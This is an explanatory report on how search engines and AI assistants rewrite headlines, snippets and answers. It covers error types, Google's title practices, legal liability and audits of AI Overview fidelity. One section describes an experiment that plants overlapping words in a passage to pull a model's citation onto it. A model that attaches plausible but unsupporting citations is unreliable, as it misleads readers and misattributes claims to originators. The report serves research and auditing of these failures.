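# AI systems that rewrite other people's messages, and who answers for the errors

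## What happens when an intermediary rewrites a message?

An online intermediary is a service that stands between the person who writes a message and the person who reads it. Some intermediaries, such as e-mail providers, pass the message on unchanged. Others, such as search engines, news feeds, phones and AI assistants, may shorten it, give it a new headline or blend it with other messages, and so determine what wording the reader sees. AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, that answer questions, often using web pages.

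The AI Overview, a generated answer with source links that Google shows above its search results, is probably the most widely read product of this kind. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put its audience at more than two billion people, by Google's count, and note that many of them may not realise a machine wrote the text. Readers cannot switch the feature off, but they can filter it out after a search. Google warns on a help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

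### Four parties and four operations

Every rewrite involves an originator, who wrote the message; an intermediary, which decides the wording that appears; a subject, the person or company that the message is about; and a reader. An invented news item shows how they relate. Suppose that a local newspaper, the *Harwick Courier*, publishes this under the headline "Auditors look into school meal bills":

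> Council auditors are examining whether the caterer Dorrin Foods overcharged three schools last year. The company denies overcharging and blames duplicate invoices on a software fault. The auditors expect to report in June.

The *Courier* is the originator, Dorrin Foods the subject, and the reader is a parent in Harwick who never opens the article.

**Cutting a snippet.** A snippet is the short text under a search result. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, software builds it mainly from the page's own text, picks the part that best fits the search, and truncates it where necessary, typically to the width of the screen. Two people who use different search terms can therefore see different snippets of the same page. The parent might see "… the caterer Dorrin Foods overcharged three schools last year. The company …". The intermediary has added only ellipses to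 the *Courier*'s words, but it has cut "Council auditors are examining whether", so an open question now reads as a finding.

**Replacing a headline.** The clickable headline of a search result, called the title link, may differ from the headline on the page. Google's *Influencing your title links in search results* lists other text on the page and the text of links to the page among the possible sources. So if a parents' forum links to the article with the words "Dorrin Foods meals rip-off", those words could appear over the *Courier*'s web address, although nobody at the *Courier* wrote them. Google has also shown headlines written by an AI model. Such a headline for this article might be "Dorrin Foods Overcharged Schools", and that wording would be the intermediary's own.

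**Condensing a single message.** The *Courier* sends its subscribers the phone alert "Auditors examine school meal bills; caterer Dorrin Foods blames software fault". The phone's software shortens it to "Dorrin Foods admits fault over school meal bills". Only "admits" and "over" are new, but "fault" now means blame instead of a defect in a program. Apple's phones have produced false news alerts by condensing in this way.

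**Merging several sources.** The parent asks a search engine whether Dorrin Foods is reliable and gets this answer: "Dorrin Foods caters for schools in Harwick. It overcharged three of them last year and failed a hygiene inspection in 2023." The material comes from the company's website, the *Courier*, and an inspection report on Dorrin Farm Foods, a different firm. The intermediary's system wrote all of the wording, and no one before it had put the overcharging and the failed inspection in one sentence.

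### How a merged answer gets its links

Most merged answers come from a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It has four steps.

1. *Query.* The reader asks a question, and the system may derive several searches from it. Google, in its guide for website owners, calls this "query fan-out". A question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to one search for herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.
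2. *Retrieval.* A search system finds pages that match those searches and passes on text from them.
3. *Generation.* A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words are likely to follow which, receives the question together with the retrieved text and composes an answer.
4. *Attachment of links.* The system places links beside the answer or its sentences, to show the reader which pages support them.

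In the Harwick example, the error could begin at retrieval, when a search for "Dorrin hygiene rating" returns the other firm's report. The system could then confuse the two firms when it generates the text.

Xu and colleagues explain that Google intends the links to let a reader trace every claim to a page, but nothing in the four steps guarantees this. The model generates new sentences rather than copying them from the retrieved pages, and it draws on its training data as well as those pages. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the resulting risk that a model may answer from memory and then add a citation that is merely plausible.

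*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes between whether a cited page supports a sentence and whether the model relied on that page to produce it. For example, a model that can name Germany's capital without consulting a document can still cite one that confirms the answer. The reader gets a good reference, even though it played no part in the answer. The model can also cite a document that mentions Berlin without saying it is the capital, which gives the reader a bad reference.

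*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that copying a few words of a model's answer into another passage can move the citation to that passage. Khan and Bhuyan gave a small open model a question and five retrieved passages, and required one citation at the end of each sentence. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the passage that supported the answer was still available. Across three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9 to 15 per cent of claims. With passages from other web pages, the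 figure was 3 per cent.

The experiment deliberately included bait, so those rates do not measure how many links go wrong in ordinary use. It also used a far smaller model than the ones behind commercial search. It does show that overlapping words can be enough to attract a link. Outside researchers cannot easily tell whether AI Overviews work this way, because they cannot see exactly which text Google's model receives. Webb (2026) acknowledges this difficulty in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Google is now placing more links close to the text they are meant to support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. This makes checking quicker for readers who check, but the linked page may still lack the information attributed to it.

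### How meaning changes

Six kinds of change account for much of what goes wrong. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Source | Rewrite | Who is harmed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of a qualifier: words that limited the claim drop out | "Auditors are examining whether Dorrin Foods overcharged schools." | "Dorrin Foods overcharged schools." | Subject |
| Contradiction: the rewrite conflicts with the source | "Dorrin Foods denies overcharging." | "Dorrin Foods admits overcharging." | Subject |
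| Merging of two entities: facts about one attach to another | "Dorrin Farm Foods failed its inspection." | "Dorrin Foods failed its inspection." | Subject |
| Stale information: a statement outlives its truth | "School breakfasts are free" (a 2023 page; the scheme has ended) | "School breakfasts are free." | Reader |
| Opinion turned into fact: the person who held the view disappears | "The meals are the worst in the county," one father said. | "The meals are the worst in the county." | Subject and reader |
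| Credit to the wrong source: a statement appears under another's name | A forum user calls the bills "a scam". | "The *Courier* calls the bills a scam." | Originator |

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) collects real cases of all six. They come from a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, in which participants from 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 assistant answers about the news. Gemini described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. In an answer about the proposal to rename the Gulf of Mexico, ChatGPT confused it with the Persian Gulf. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern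 history", which was a politician's view in an interview.

The reader's loss is clearest when the answer guides what they do. One Copilot answer on bird flu included the claim that a vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford", based on a BBC page from 2006. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the pages it cited.

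Originators are harmed differently, because their names make the error credible. Gemini wrongly listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán, a serious error for a broadcaster that has to be impartial. Gemini also supplied links to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that had never existed, and NRK feared that readers would suspect it of quietly deleting coverage of polarising topics.

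The subject of a rewritten message may never see it. Dorrin Foods can read the *Courier* and ask for a correction, but snippets vary with the search, and the company cannot see the answer that a particular parent or school received.

Researchers also classify these errors in other ways. *Where did you get that?* (2025) classifies mistakes in summaries by the part of the statement that is wrong: the predicate ("admits" for "denies"), the entity, or a circumstance such as time or place. It has a separate class for information absent from the source. Xu and colleagues compare each claim in an AI Overview with the pages it cites. They count a claim as inconsistent if a page contradicts it, the pages conflict with one another, or no page contains it. This report calls all three kinds unsupported claims. One overview contradicted its source by describing the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the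 Moon, when the source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said Coachella festival tickets were available on a site called AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned.

Xu and colleagues label that last kind "omitted", meaning that the *source* lacks the claim, whereas an omission in the table above is something the source contains but the *rewrite* lacks. An audit that checks a rewrite claim by claim can miss what was left out. For example, ChatGPT's answer to a question about climate change gave 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024 as intensified by climate change. Both numbers were in the source, but the answer left out the source's explanation that only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to judge. Without it, a reader takes the proportion to be 25 out of 219 instead of 25 out of 29.

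### Fidelity and accuracy

A rewrite is faithful if it agrees with the source it cites, and accurate if it agrees with the facts. In a case from Yezza and colleagues, Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden was not one of them. The answer was faithful to a 2023 Canadian news article but inaccurate, because Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO had 32 members by the time Copilot answered.

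A rewrite can also be true and still misrepresent its source. If the Harwick auditors conclude in June that Dorrin Foods did overcharge, "Dorrin Foods Overcharged Schools" will turn out to have been accurate, but it will still have misrepresented an article that left the matter open.

Correct AI answers often lack full support from the sources they cite. Oumi, a company that makes software for checking AI output, tested AI Overviews on factual questions with known answers. Webb reports that about 91 per cent gave the correct answer, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources. The gap is partly due to different standards, since an overview counted as correct if it got the question right, but as fully supported only if the sources also backed every further claim in it.

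More surprisingly, Agnoli and colleagues found no correlation for health questions between how well an overview's statements matched the cited pages and how well the overview met criteria written by physicians, though there was a very weak correlation among shorter questions. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. The researchers offer three explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data: the web pages may be outdated or disagree with medical consensus, the model may answer mostly from its training, or the system may look for citations after it has written the answer. Under any of these explanations, whether health advice has a supporting link is poor evidence of whether it is right.

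### Defamation and safe harbour

Defamation law protects reputation. A claimant must generally show that someone communicated a statement to at least one other person, that the statement referred to the claimant, and that it would lower the claimant in the eyes of ordinary people. Truth is a defence, though countries differ on who must prove what. In England the publisher has to show that the statement was substantially true, while in the United States the claimant must usually show that it was false and that the publisher was at fault. Small changes of wording can matter, because English courts distinguish an allegation of guilt from an allegation that there are grounds to investigate. The snippet about Dorrin Foods and the article behind it differ in exactly this way. Repeating a statement accurately is not a general defence either, because in common-law countries a person who repeats someone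 else's libel is ordinarily liable for it too. The claim belongs to the subject of the statement. A misled reader has no claim in defamation, and an originator has one only if the false credit damages its own reputation.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a service from liability for content that others supply. The reasoning is that a company carrying millions of messages cannot check each one, and would block much lawful speech if it had to answer for all of them. Many safe harbours last only until someone notifies the service. The European Union's Digital Services Act protects a hosting service that does not know of illegal content, provided it removes the content promptly once it learns of it. The American rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is broader. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and notice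 alone does not end the protection. Both rules assume that the content came from another person. That holds for the *Courier*'s article on a hosting company's server. It is less clear for a snippet, because the intermediary chose which of the *Courier*'s words to show. The sentence that joined the overcharging to the failed inspection came from the intermediary's own system.

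## How much do search engines and news feeds change headlines and snippets?

Google was rewording search results long before it used language models to write headlines. *More information on how Google generates titles for web page results* (Google, 2021) dates the practice to 2012. Many of the changes are small, and some correct a publisher's mistake. In late 2025, Google began putting AI-written headlines on stories in Discover, the personalised feed of articles in its phone app. In March 2026, it confirmed that it was testing them in search results too. Search marketers have counted the older changes and academics have audited snippets, but nobody appears to have published an error rate for the AI-written headlines.

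### How Google chooses a title and a snippet

A web page usually has several titles. The title element, a line in the page's code, appears on the browser tab. The headline appears on the page itself. Social media sites use a third title, og:title, when someone shares the page. Publishers often word these differently on purpose. The *Harwick Courier* might put "Auditors look into school meal bills" above its article but "Dorrin Foods: auditors examine school meal bills | Harwick Courier" in the title element, because people search for the company by name.

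Google lists nine possible sources for a title link. Eight come from the publisher's site, including the title element, the headline, smaller headings and any other text on the page. Google added og:title in August 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now May Use Your OG Title For Title Links Search Snippets* (2024). The ninth is the text of links that point to the page, which Google relies on when a site blocks its software from reading the page. The list does not include text written by an AI model.

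Google usually uses a page's title element as the title link in search results, but departs from it when it looks defective. Google gives the example of a university page with the title element "2020 admissions criteria" and the headline "2021 admissions criteria", where the software may use the later date. If a shop's title element mentions teddy bears and polar bears but its stock keeps changing, the title link may become "Stuffed animals". Google may also add a season number when a forum about a television show gives every season's page the same title, or use other text when the title element is in a different language from the page. The changed title in the university example describes the page more accurately than the original, so a count of changed titles would include some that aren't errors.

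In August 2021, Google overhauled the system that produces titles for its search results. The old system adapted some titles to the reader's search. According to Google (2021), a title is now meant to describe the page whatever the search, and the software takes more from visible headings when a title element is too long, too generic or stuffed with search terms. Search Engine Land quotes Google as saying it made the change because the new titles were more readable and searchers in its tests preferred them. After feedback from site owners, Google adjusted the system to use title elements for about 87 per cent of results, up from about 80 per cent.

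Google's rules for snippets are looser. It draws them from the page's own text and sometimes from the meta description, a summary that publishers write for search engines and that visitors to the page do not see. Google's documentation used to present the meta description as one of two main ways for site owners to suggest a snippet, but it now stresses the page's own text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Search Result Snippets Generated Primarily From Page Content* compares the two versions. Publishers can shorten or block a snippet, but they cannot dictate its wording.

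### Counts of changed titles

People cite two figures for how often Google changes titles, 61 per cent and 76 per cent. Both come from people who work in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting websites more visitors from search engines. They sell advice on writing titles, so they have some interest in showing that titles are a problem, though they also have the tools to collect the data.

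The lower figure comes from Zyppy's *Google Rewrites 61% of Page Title Tags [SEO Study]*. Zyppy, an SEO company, compared 80,959 title elements from 2,370 sites with the titles Google displayed on desktop computers in early 2022, and found that 61.6 per cent differed. It collected Google's versions through "site:" searches, which restrict results to one site or address and which ordinary readers rarely use. Zyppy suspects that the true figure is higher, because titles can vary with the search.

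Google changed 99.9 per cent of titles longer than 70 characters, but only 39 to 42 per cent of those with 51 to 60 characters. Google cuts off titles that do not fit the screen, so many of the changes to long titles were probably just truncation.

The higher figure comes from McAlpin (2025), *How Often Does Google Change Title Tags and Why?* McAlpin, an SEO consultant, tracked search results for selected keywords and collected the pages' title elements on the same day. Google had changed 18,924 titles and left 5,962 alone, a rate of 76 per cent. The analysis covered only the top 20 results for each search, according to Search Engine Land's shorter account, *Google changed 76% of title tags in Q1 2025*. Health made up 57 per cent of the results, but the rate was between 75 and 77 per cent for health, law, finance and everything else.

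McAlpin treats the rise from 61 to 76 per cent as real. The two studies used different kinds of search and different pages, and those differences alone could explain the gap.

Most of the changes McAlpin counted are also less serious than the total might lead readers to think, because in 63 per cent of the changed titles Google had removed a brand name. For example, it cut "Mayo Clinic" from "High-protein diets: Are they safe? - Mayo Clinic". Google says it may leave out a site's name when the search result already displays it elsewhere. Setting those cases aside leaves about 28 per cent of all titles with some other kind of change. It is unclear how much of the original content the changed titles kept, because McAlpin reports 35 per cent in one place and about 62 per cent in another.

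These counts seem to conflict with Google's statement that it uses title elements 87 per cent of the time. Much of the conflict may come from definitions. When Google removes a brand name from a title element, the remaining words still come from that element, so Google can count it as used while an SEO consultant counts it as changed. This difference probably does not explain an early count by Semrush, a maker of SEO software. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Semrush* (2021), the number of results showing the title element fell by 77 per cent on average after the August 2021 change, and the page's main heading replaced it in about three-quarters of those cases. Semrush looked at only 2,000 pages, before Google made its September adjustment.

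None of these studies tested whether the new title gave a wrong impression of the page.

### Audits of snippets

Academics have paid more attention to snippets, mostly out of concern about elections. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets*, asked whether snippets are more partisan than the pages they come from. In October 2018 they collected 88,745 pages of Google results for politicians' names, partisan phrases and the related searches Google suggested.

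To measure partisanship they used speeches and letters by 20 Democrats and 19 Republicans. Each word or two-word phrase received the score

(R − D) / (R + D),

where R is the probability that the term appears in Republican text and D the probability that it appears in Democratic text. A term that only Republicans use scores 1, and one that only Democrats use scores −1. "Death tax" scored 0.98 and "climate crisis" −0.91. The score of a snippet or a page was the average of the strongly partisan terms in it, leaving out any words from the search itself.

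Many snippets contained no partisan terms, so Hu and colleagues could score only 17 or 33 per cent of their pairs of snippet and page, depending on how strict they were about which terms to count. Of the scored snippets, 54 to 58 per cent were more partisan than the page, 19 to 24 per cent leaned the opposite way, and only 3 to 4 per cent were less partisan. The results were similar for left-leaning and right-leaning searches.

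Hu and colleagues think it very unlikely that Google intended this. They attribute it to Google's software, which is more likely to select text from the top of a page and from its hidden descriptions, where writers tend to put partisan terms and quotations from politicians.

Much of the effect may also arise because snippets contain so few partisan terms. The average snippet contained one or two, while the average page contained 30 to 52. Suppose a page has 18 Republican terms scoring 0.9 and 12 Democratic terms scoring −0.9, giving it an average of 0.18. A snippet whose only partisan term is Republican scores 0.9 and counts as more partisan than the page, while one whose only partisan term is Democratic counts as leaning the other way. Software that picked one term at random would therefore amplify the page's partisanship 60 per cent of the time and reverse it 40 per cent of the time, without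 favouring partisan text. Comparing Google's snippets with random excerpts of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the way the software selects text.

The finding still matters to readers, who see the snippet however it came about. But the study measured vocabulary and could not account for negation or sarcasm, and a snippet can use a party's favourite phrase while still being faithful to the page.

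Lurie's *Google Says So(S)* (2021) comes closer to measuring fidelity. California's Secretary of State, who must stay neutral, runs elections and publishes a guide to the ballot propositions with arguments for and against each. In the week before the 2020 election, Lurie ran five kinds of search for each of the 12 propositions on four separate days. On the first day, 28 October, 21 of the 58 snippets from the Secretary of State's website (36 per cent) made the office seem to take a side. Google's software had taken text from other parts of the guide, such as the campaigners' arguments, instead of the neutral summary. In the earlier table, this error is credit to the wrong source, and it can occur even when a snippet copies an argument word for word.

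Lurie calls the problem distortion rather than bias. If half the snippets had said yes and half no, the results would have looked balanced, but each snippet would have misrepresented the office.

Only three more cases appeared on the other days, all on 2 November, bringing the total to 24 of 230 snippets. Lurie suspects that Google adjusted its software after the cybersecurity expert Tom Kemp drew attention to the problem in a blog post, but could not confirm this. The 36 per cent figure comes from one day and one website, and a single person classified the snippets. Still, it shows that a respected source's snippets can go badly wrong when many people are relying on them, and the quick improvement suggests that the problem was fixable.

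Both audits are several years old and cover snippets copied from pages. Google has since been testing Web Guide, a search tool in which an AI model writes the description under each result, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

### From copied titles to generated ones

In December 2025 Google described Discover's AI-written headlines as a small interface experiment that only some users would see, but about a month later, in January 2026, it was calling them a feature and said they did well on user satisfaction (Search Engine Journal, *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search*). heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) reports that the headlines are now standard in the United States.

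One line that Google displayed read "US reverses foreign drone ban" and promoted an article in the technology magazine PCMag that reported the opposite. Google says such lines are titles for "trending topics", not headlines for particular articles. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) points out that they look like headlines and often link to a single story. When a line appears above a single article, readers have little reason to take it for a topic name.

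Staff at The Verge, a technology news site, discovered the Search test when they noticed headlines in Google's results that they had not written. Google confirmed in March 2026 that AI was responsible. Its spokespeople called the test "a small and narrow experiment" without approval for a fuller launch (Jungco, 2026, *Google’s AI Is Rewriting Headlines*). Google also changed the titles of "other websites" as well as those of news stories, according to 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*.

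The table sets replacements from Discover and the Search test beside some that McAlpin collected from ordinary results in 2025.

| Where | Original | Replacement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover, AI-written | PCMag article reporting the opposite | "US reverses foreign drone ban" | Contradiction |
| Search test, The Verge | "… 'cheat on everything' AI tool and it didn't help me cheat on anything" | "'Cheat on everything' AI tool" | Omission of a qualifier: the reviewer's verdict is gone |
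| Search test, The Verge | "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" | "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again" | Credit to the wrong source: Google's joke appears as The Verge's |
| Ordinary search | "The 10 Best Protein Powders for Building Muscle in 2023, According to Registered Dietitians" | Same title, ending at "Building Muscle" | Opinion turned into fact; the missing year also hides that the list may be stale |
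| Ordinary search | "Selecting and Effectively Using Protein Supplements" | "Best Protein Supplements: Comparing Popular Brands" | Unsupported claim, if the page does not compare brands |
| Ordinary search | "Offer in compromise \| Internal Revenue Service" | "Offer in compromise" | Loss of the originator's name, harmless if the result shows it elsewhere |

The replacement headline in the "cheat on everything" case is a fragment of the original, and an ordinary program could have produced it by cutting words. Yet heise online found that it sounded more like a presentation or marketing of the tool than a criticism of it. The protein powder title lost its date and its mention of dietitians in the same way. Generating text adds a further risk, because a model can write something that contradicts the article, as in the drone case.

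Accounts of the Copilot headline differ slightly. Search Engine Journal reports that the phrase appeared nowhere in the article, while Google told CJR that a language model had generated the headline from text on the page. Both can be true, since a model can reword an article's text. The replacement is at fault because it attributes a wisecrack to a publication that never made it, even though the headline is not clearly false.

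### Google's reasons and the publishers' objections

Google said its Search test aimed to match titles better to what people search for and to encourage them to engage with web content. This partly reverses its 2021 move towards titles that describe a page regardless of the search. Matching may help searchers. Someone looking for a daily protein allowance may well be glad to see "How Much Protein Do You Need Every Day?" in place of "Dietary Reference Intakes for Macronutrients", another pair in McAlpin's data.

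But matching a headline to a search also favours the words the reader already has in mind. A person who searches for the "cheat on everything" tool probably does not know that a reviewer found it useless, and the replacement headline left that out.

Google has not explained how it measured user satisfaction with Discover, so the argument based on it is hard to assess. heise online suspects that wrong headlines frustrate many readers but also attract many clicks. If the measure depends largely on clicks, a misleading headline could score well.

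Publishers object first to losing control. Sean Hollister of The Verge compared Google to a bookstore that tears the covers off its books and changes their titles. Pixel Envy's *In a ‘Test’, Google Is Automatically Rewriting News Headlines* also quotes him describing an "unspoken promise" of Google Search, that the website you click is the website you get. But Google had been replacing titles since 2012, so this overstates how faithfully it showed headlines in the past. The complaint that rewriting changes a headline's meaning is stronger, and the "cheat on everything" headline supports it.

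A second objection, from Louisa Frahm, who directs SEO at the sports broadcaster ESPN, is that altered headlines which misrepresent the facts would damage an audience's trust over time. Google did not label the headlines it changed for The Verge's articles, so readers would naturally assume The Verge had written them. Search Engine Journal reports that Google also gives publishers no way to opt out of title changes and no tool that shows them, so editors have to check by hand. Manual checks can still miss changes. When heise online searched from Germany on 22 March 2026, both of The Verge's articles appeared under their original headlines, possibly because Google was testing the changes only in certain regions or with certain users.

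Discover is particularly important to publishers. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 of them, in which Discover's share of their visitors from Google had risen from 37 to about 68 per cent.

AI-written headlines are a regular feature of Discover in the United States, but in Search they have only been a test so far. Google said in March that anything it launched on the basis of the Search experiment would not use a generative model, though it did not say what it would use instead. In April it told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments in future. That appears to be its latest public position as of early December 2026.

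Google expects more care from websites. In October 2026, it began telling sites to "manually factcheck and review" all AI-generated content before publishing it, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines*. The advice also covers titles and other descriptive data, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*. A person who compared the drone headline with the article would have caught the mistake, but Google's reported statements about Discover give no sign that anyone makes such a comparison.

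### What nobody has measured

Journalists noticed the known errors in AI-written headlines, often on their own articles. These cases show that errors happen, but nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many headlines Google generated and how many of those had errors. Google could work out the rate from its own records, but it has published neither the rate nor the number of headlines.

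Discover would be harder for outsiders to audit than Search. Lurie could choose a set of searches and repeat them on different days, but Discover has no search to repeat and shows each person a different selection. Researchers would probably need volunteers to record what appeared on their phones, and would then have to compare each headline with its article. Ordinary title links are easier to audit because McAlpin's data already pair nearly 19,000 original titles with their replacements. Readers could compare a random sample of these with the pages to estimate how many of the changes mislead.

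## How often do AI Overviews say things their sources do not?

Researchers know more about errors in AI Overviews than about errors in AI-written headlines, because overviews link to their sources and anyone can check them against those pages. Xu and colleagues checked thousands of overviews in spring 2026. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims, and 58 per cent of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Two other audits found that a third or more of claims were unsupported, probably because they used harder questions and stricter tests of support.

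### Splitting answers into claims

An overview can contain a dozen correct statements and one false one, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. Claim-by-claim checking splits the text into statements and compares each with the sources. In the broadcasters' study of AI assistants, people judged the answers. Xu and colleagues had far too many statements for people to check, so they used a language model for most of the work.

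The researchers took their searches from Google Trends, a public service that shows which searches are popular or rising. Each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the trending searches in 19 categories and entered them into Google through a browser with no history or cookies, so that earlier searches could not influence the results. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7 per cent) produced an overview. Searches phrased as questions produced one 65 per cent of the time, and other searches less than 10 per cent. The researchers' software saved the text and links of each overview and downloaded the cited pages.

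The language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into claims. The first sentence of one overview gave the dates, city and two venues of the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams pick new players. Grok split this sentence into two claims, one with the dates and city and the other with the venues. The whole overview yielded 13 claims.

Agnoli and colleagues found an overview with an instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. Grok would not have counted that instruction as a claim, because Xu and colleagues told it to skip opinions, recommendations and advice.

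Grok then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and assigned it one of five labels. The analysis covered 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews and excluded overviews that contained no checkable claims or cited only social media.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 82,933 | 84.6% |
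| Vague | The pages support the claim in broader or less specific terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony) | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* was Dan Levy's first feature film as director, in 2024 (one page dates it to 2023, another to 2024) | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop without entering orbit) | 2,609 | 2.7% |
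| Omitted | No cited page contains the claim | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The last three labels together cover 10,816 unsupported claims, or 11.0 per cent. Not all of these claims are false. AXS might sell Coachella tickets, and one of the two dates for *Good Grief* is presumably right. Incorrect claims are more serious, because readers who trust the link will believe the page supports a claim it contradicts. False statements can also have legal consequences. In June 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported one such ruling.

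The Vague label is rather generous. The Oscars claim counts as supported, even though last year's finishing time is weak evidence for this year's. If all Vague claims counted as unsupported, the unsupported share would rise to 15.4 per cent.

### Did the language model judge correctly?

Two people checked both stages of Grok's work. For the splitting stage, they read 100 overviews and the 1,379 claims Grok had extracted from them. They found 24 faulty claims, half of which made no sense on their own, and none that misstated the overview. But Grok had missed 273 facts, about one in six. The audit therefore undercounted the facts in an average overview, and the missed facts may have been better or worse supported by their sources than the rest.

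For the labelling stage, the two people judged 20 claims under each label and agreed with Grok's labels on 98 of the 100. The other two labels, one Clear and one Vague, were too lenient.

Twenty claims per label is a small sample. This matters most for the Clear label, which covers so many claims that even a low error rate would change the total. If one in 20 Clear claims actually lacked support, the unsupported share would be about 15 per cent instead of 11. A single mistake is not enough to establish that rate, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

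### From claims to overviews

Dividing 98,020 claims by 7,491 overviews gives about 13 claims each. With 11.0 per cent of them unsupported, the average overview has

13.1 × 0.110 ≈ 1.4

unsupported claims. It would be easy to conclude that nearly every overview has one, but an average does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose ten overviews have 13 claims each and 14 of the 130 claims are unsupported. One overview could contain 13 of them and another the last one, leaving eight without any. Or the 14 could be spread across all ten.

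If each claim had an independent 11 per cent chance of being unsupported, an overview with 13 claims would be free of them with probability

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22,

and about 78 per cent of overviews would contain at least one. In fact, Xu and colleagues found that 3,141 overviews (41.9 per cent) had support for every claim, so 58.1 per cent had at least one failure. The gap suggests that unsupported claims tend to occur together, though some of it arises because overviews vary in length and short ones have fewer chances to go wrong. Overviews with any unsupported claims had about 2.5 on average.

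The sources supported fewer than half of the claims in only 205 overviews (2.7 per cent), and none of the claims in 64 of those.

### How firm is the 11 per cent?

The audit's figure is probably too high, partly because Xu and colleagues did not download pages from nine social media and video platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which often require a login and block automated visitors. If a claim came from a YouTube video, Grok did not have the evidence for it. About 60 per cent of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted were in overviews that cited at least one page from a social or video platform. If those pages supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3 per cent, which Xu and colleagues treat as the lowest plausible figure.

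That assumption seems too generous. Even if a video supported an Incorrect claim, another cited page would still contradict it, so the claim would only become Ambiguous. Counting only the Omitted claims as supported gives a minimum of about 6.7 per cent.

Timing caused other false alarms. An overview about today's weather takes its temperatures from a live feed, but the software read the cited weather page hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. Largely for this reason, the software found support for only 48 per cent of claims in the climate category. Searches about school closures caused a similar problem in the jobs and education category. When searches for live information were excluded from the other affected categories, the share of supported claims was between 86 and 95 per cent in every category except climate.

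The sample also limits how widely the figure applies. Trending searches are mostly about the news, and sport and entertainment accounted for more than half of the overviews. Health overviews were the best supported of any category, at 94.8 per cent, but there were only 74 of them. All the searches came from one location in Virginia, so the results might differ in other countries.

Overviews also change from day to day. Xu and colleagues compared overviews that Google produced for the same search on different days, and only 0.06 per cent of the pairs had identical text. The 11 per cent is therefore an average over changing answers. A reader who returns to check an error may find a different answer.

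### Do better sources help?

Xu and colleagues found that how accurately AI Overviews reflected their sources was largely independent of the sources' quality. A model can distort even an excellent page, so directing it to better websites would not by itself prevent unsupported claims.

The cited websites were fairly credible. They averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings, compared with 0.61 for websites on the first page of ordinary results. But the scale covered only about 60 per cent of the cited links, and an alternative measure based on links between news sites showed no significant difference.

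Nearly 30 per cent of the domains (website addresses, such as nhs.uk) that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Google describes overviews as "backed up by top web results", which might lead readers to expect the same websites in both places. Query fan-out may explain part of the difference, because a page can rank highly for one of the extra searches Google derives from a question but not for the question itself. The missing domains scored slightly higher for credibility than the others, so their absence is not a sign of poor quality.

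Search engines can also reach similar answers through very different sources. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared Google with Baidu, a Chinese search engine that also generates overviews. The researchers took 500 English searches from real Bing queries, translated them into Chinese, and ran both versions on both engines from Milan in June and July 2026. Google showed an overview for about 97 per cent of searches in either language, while Baidu showed one for 82 per cent in Chinese and 4 per cent in English.

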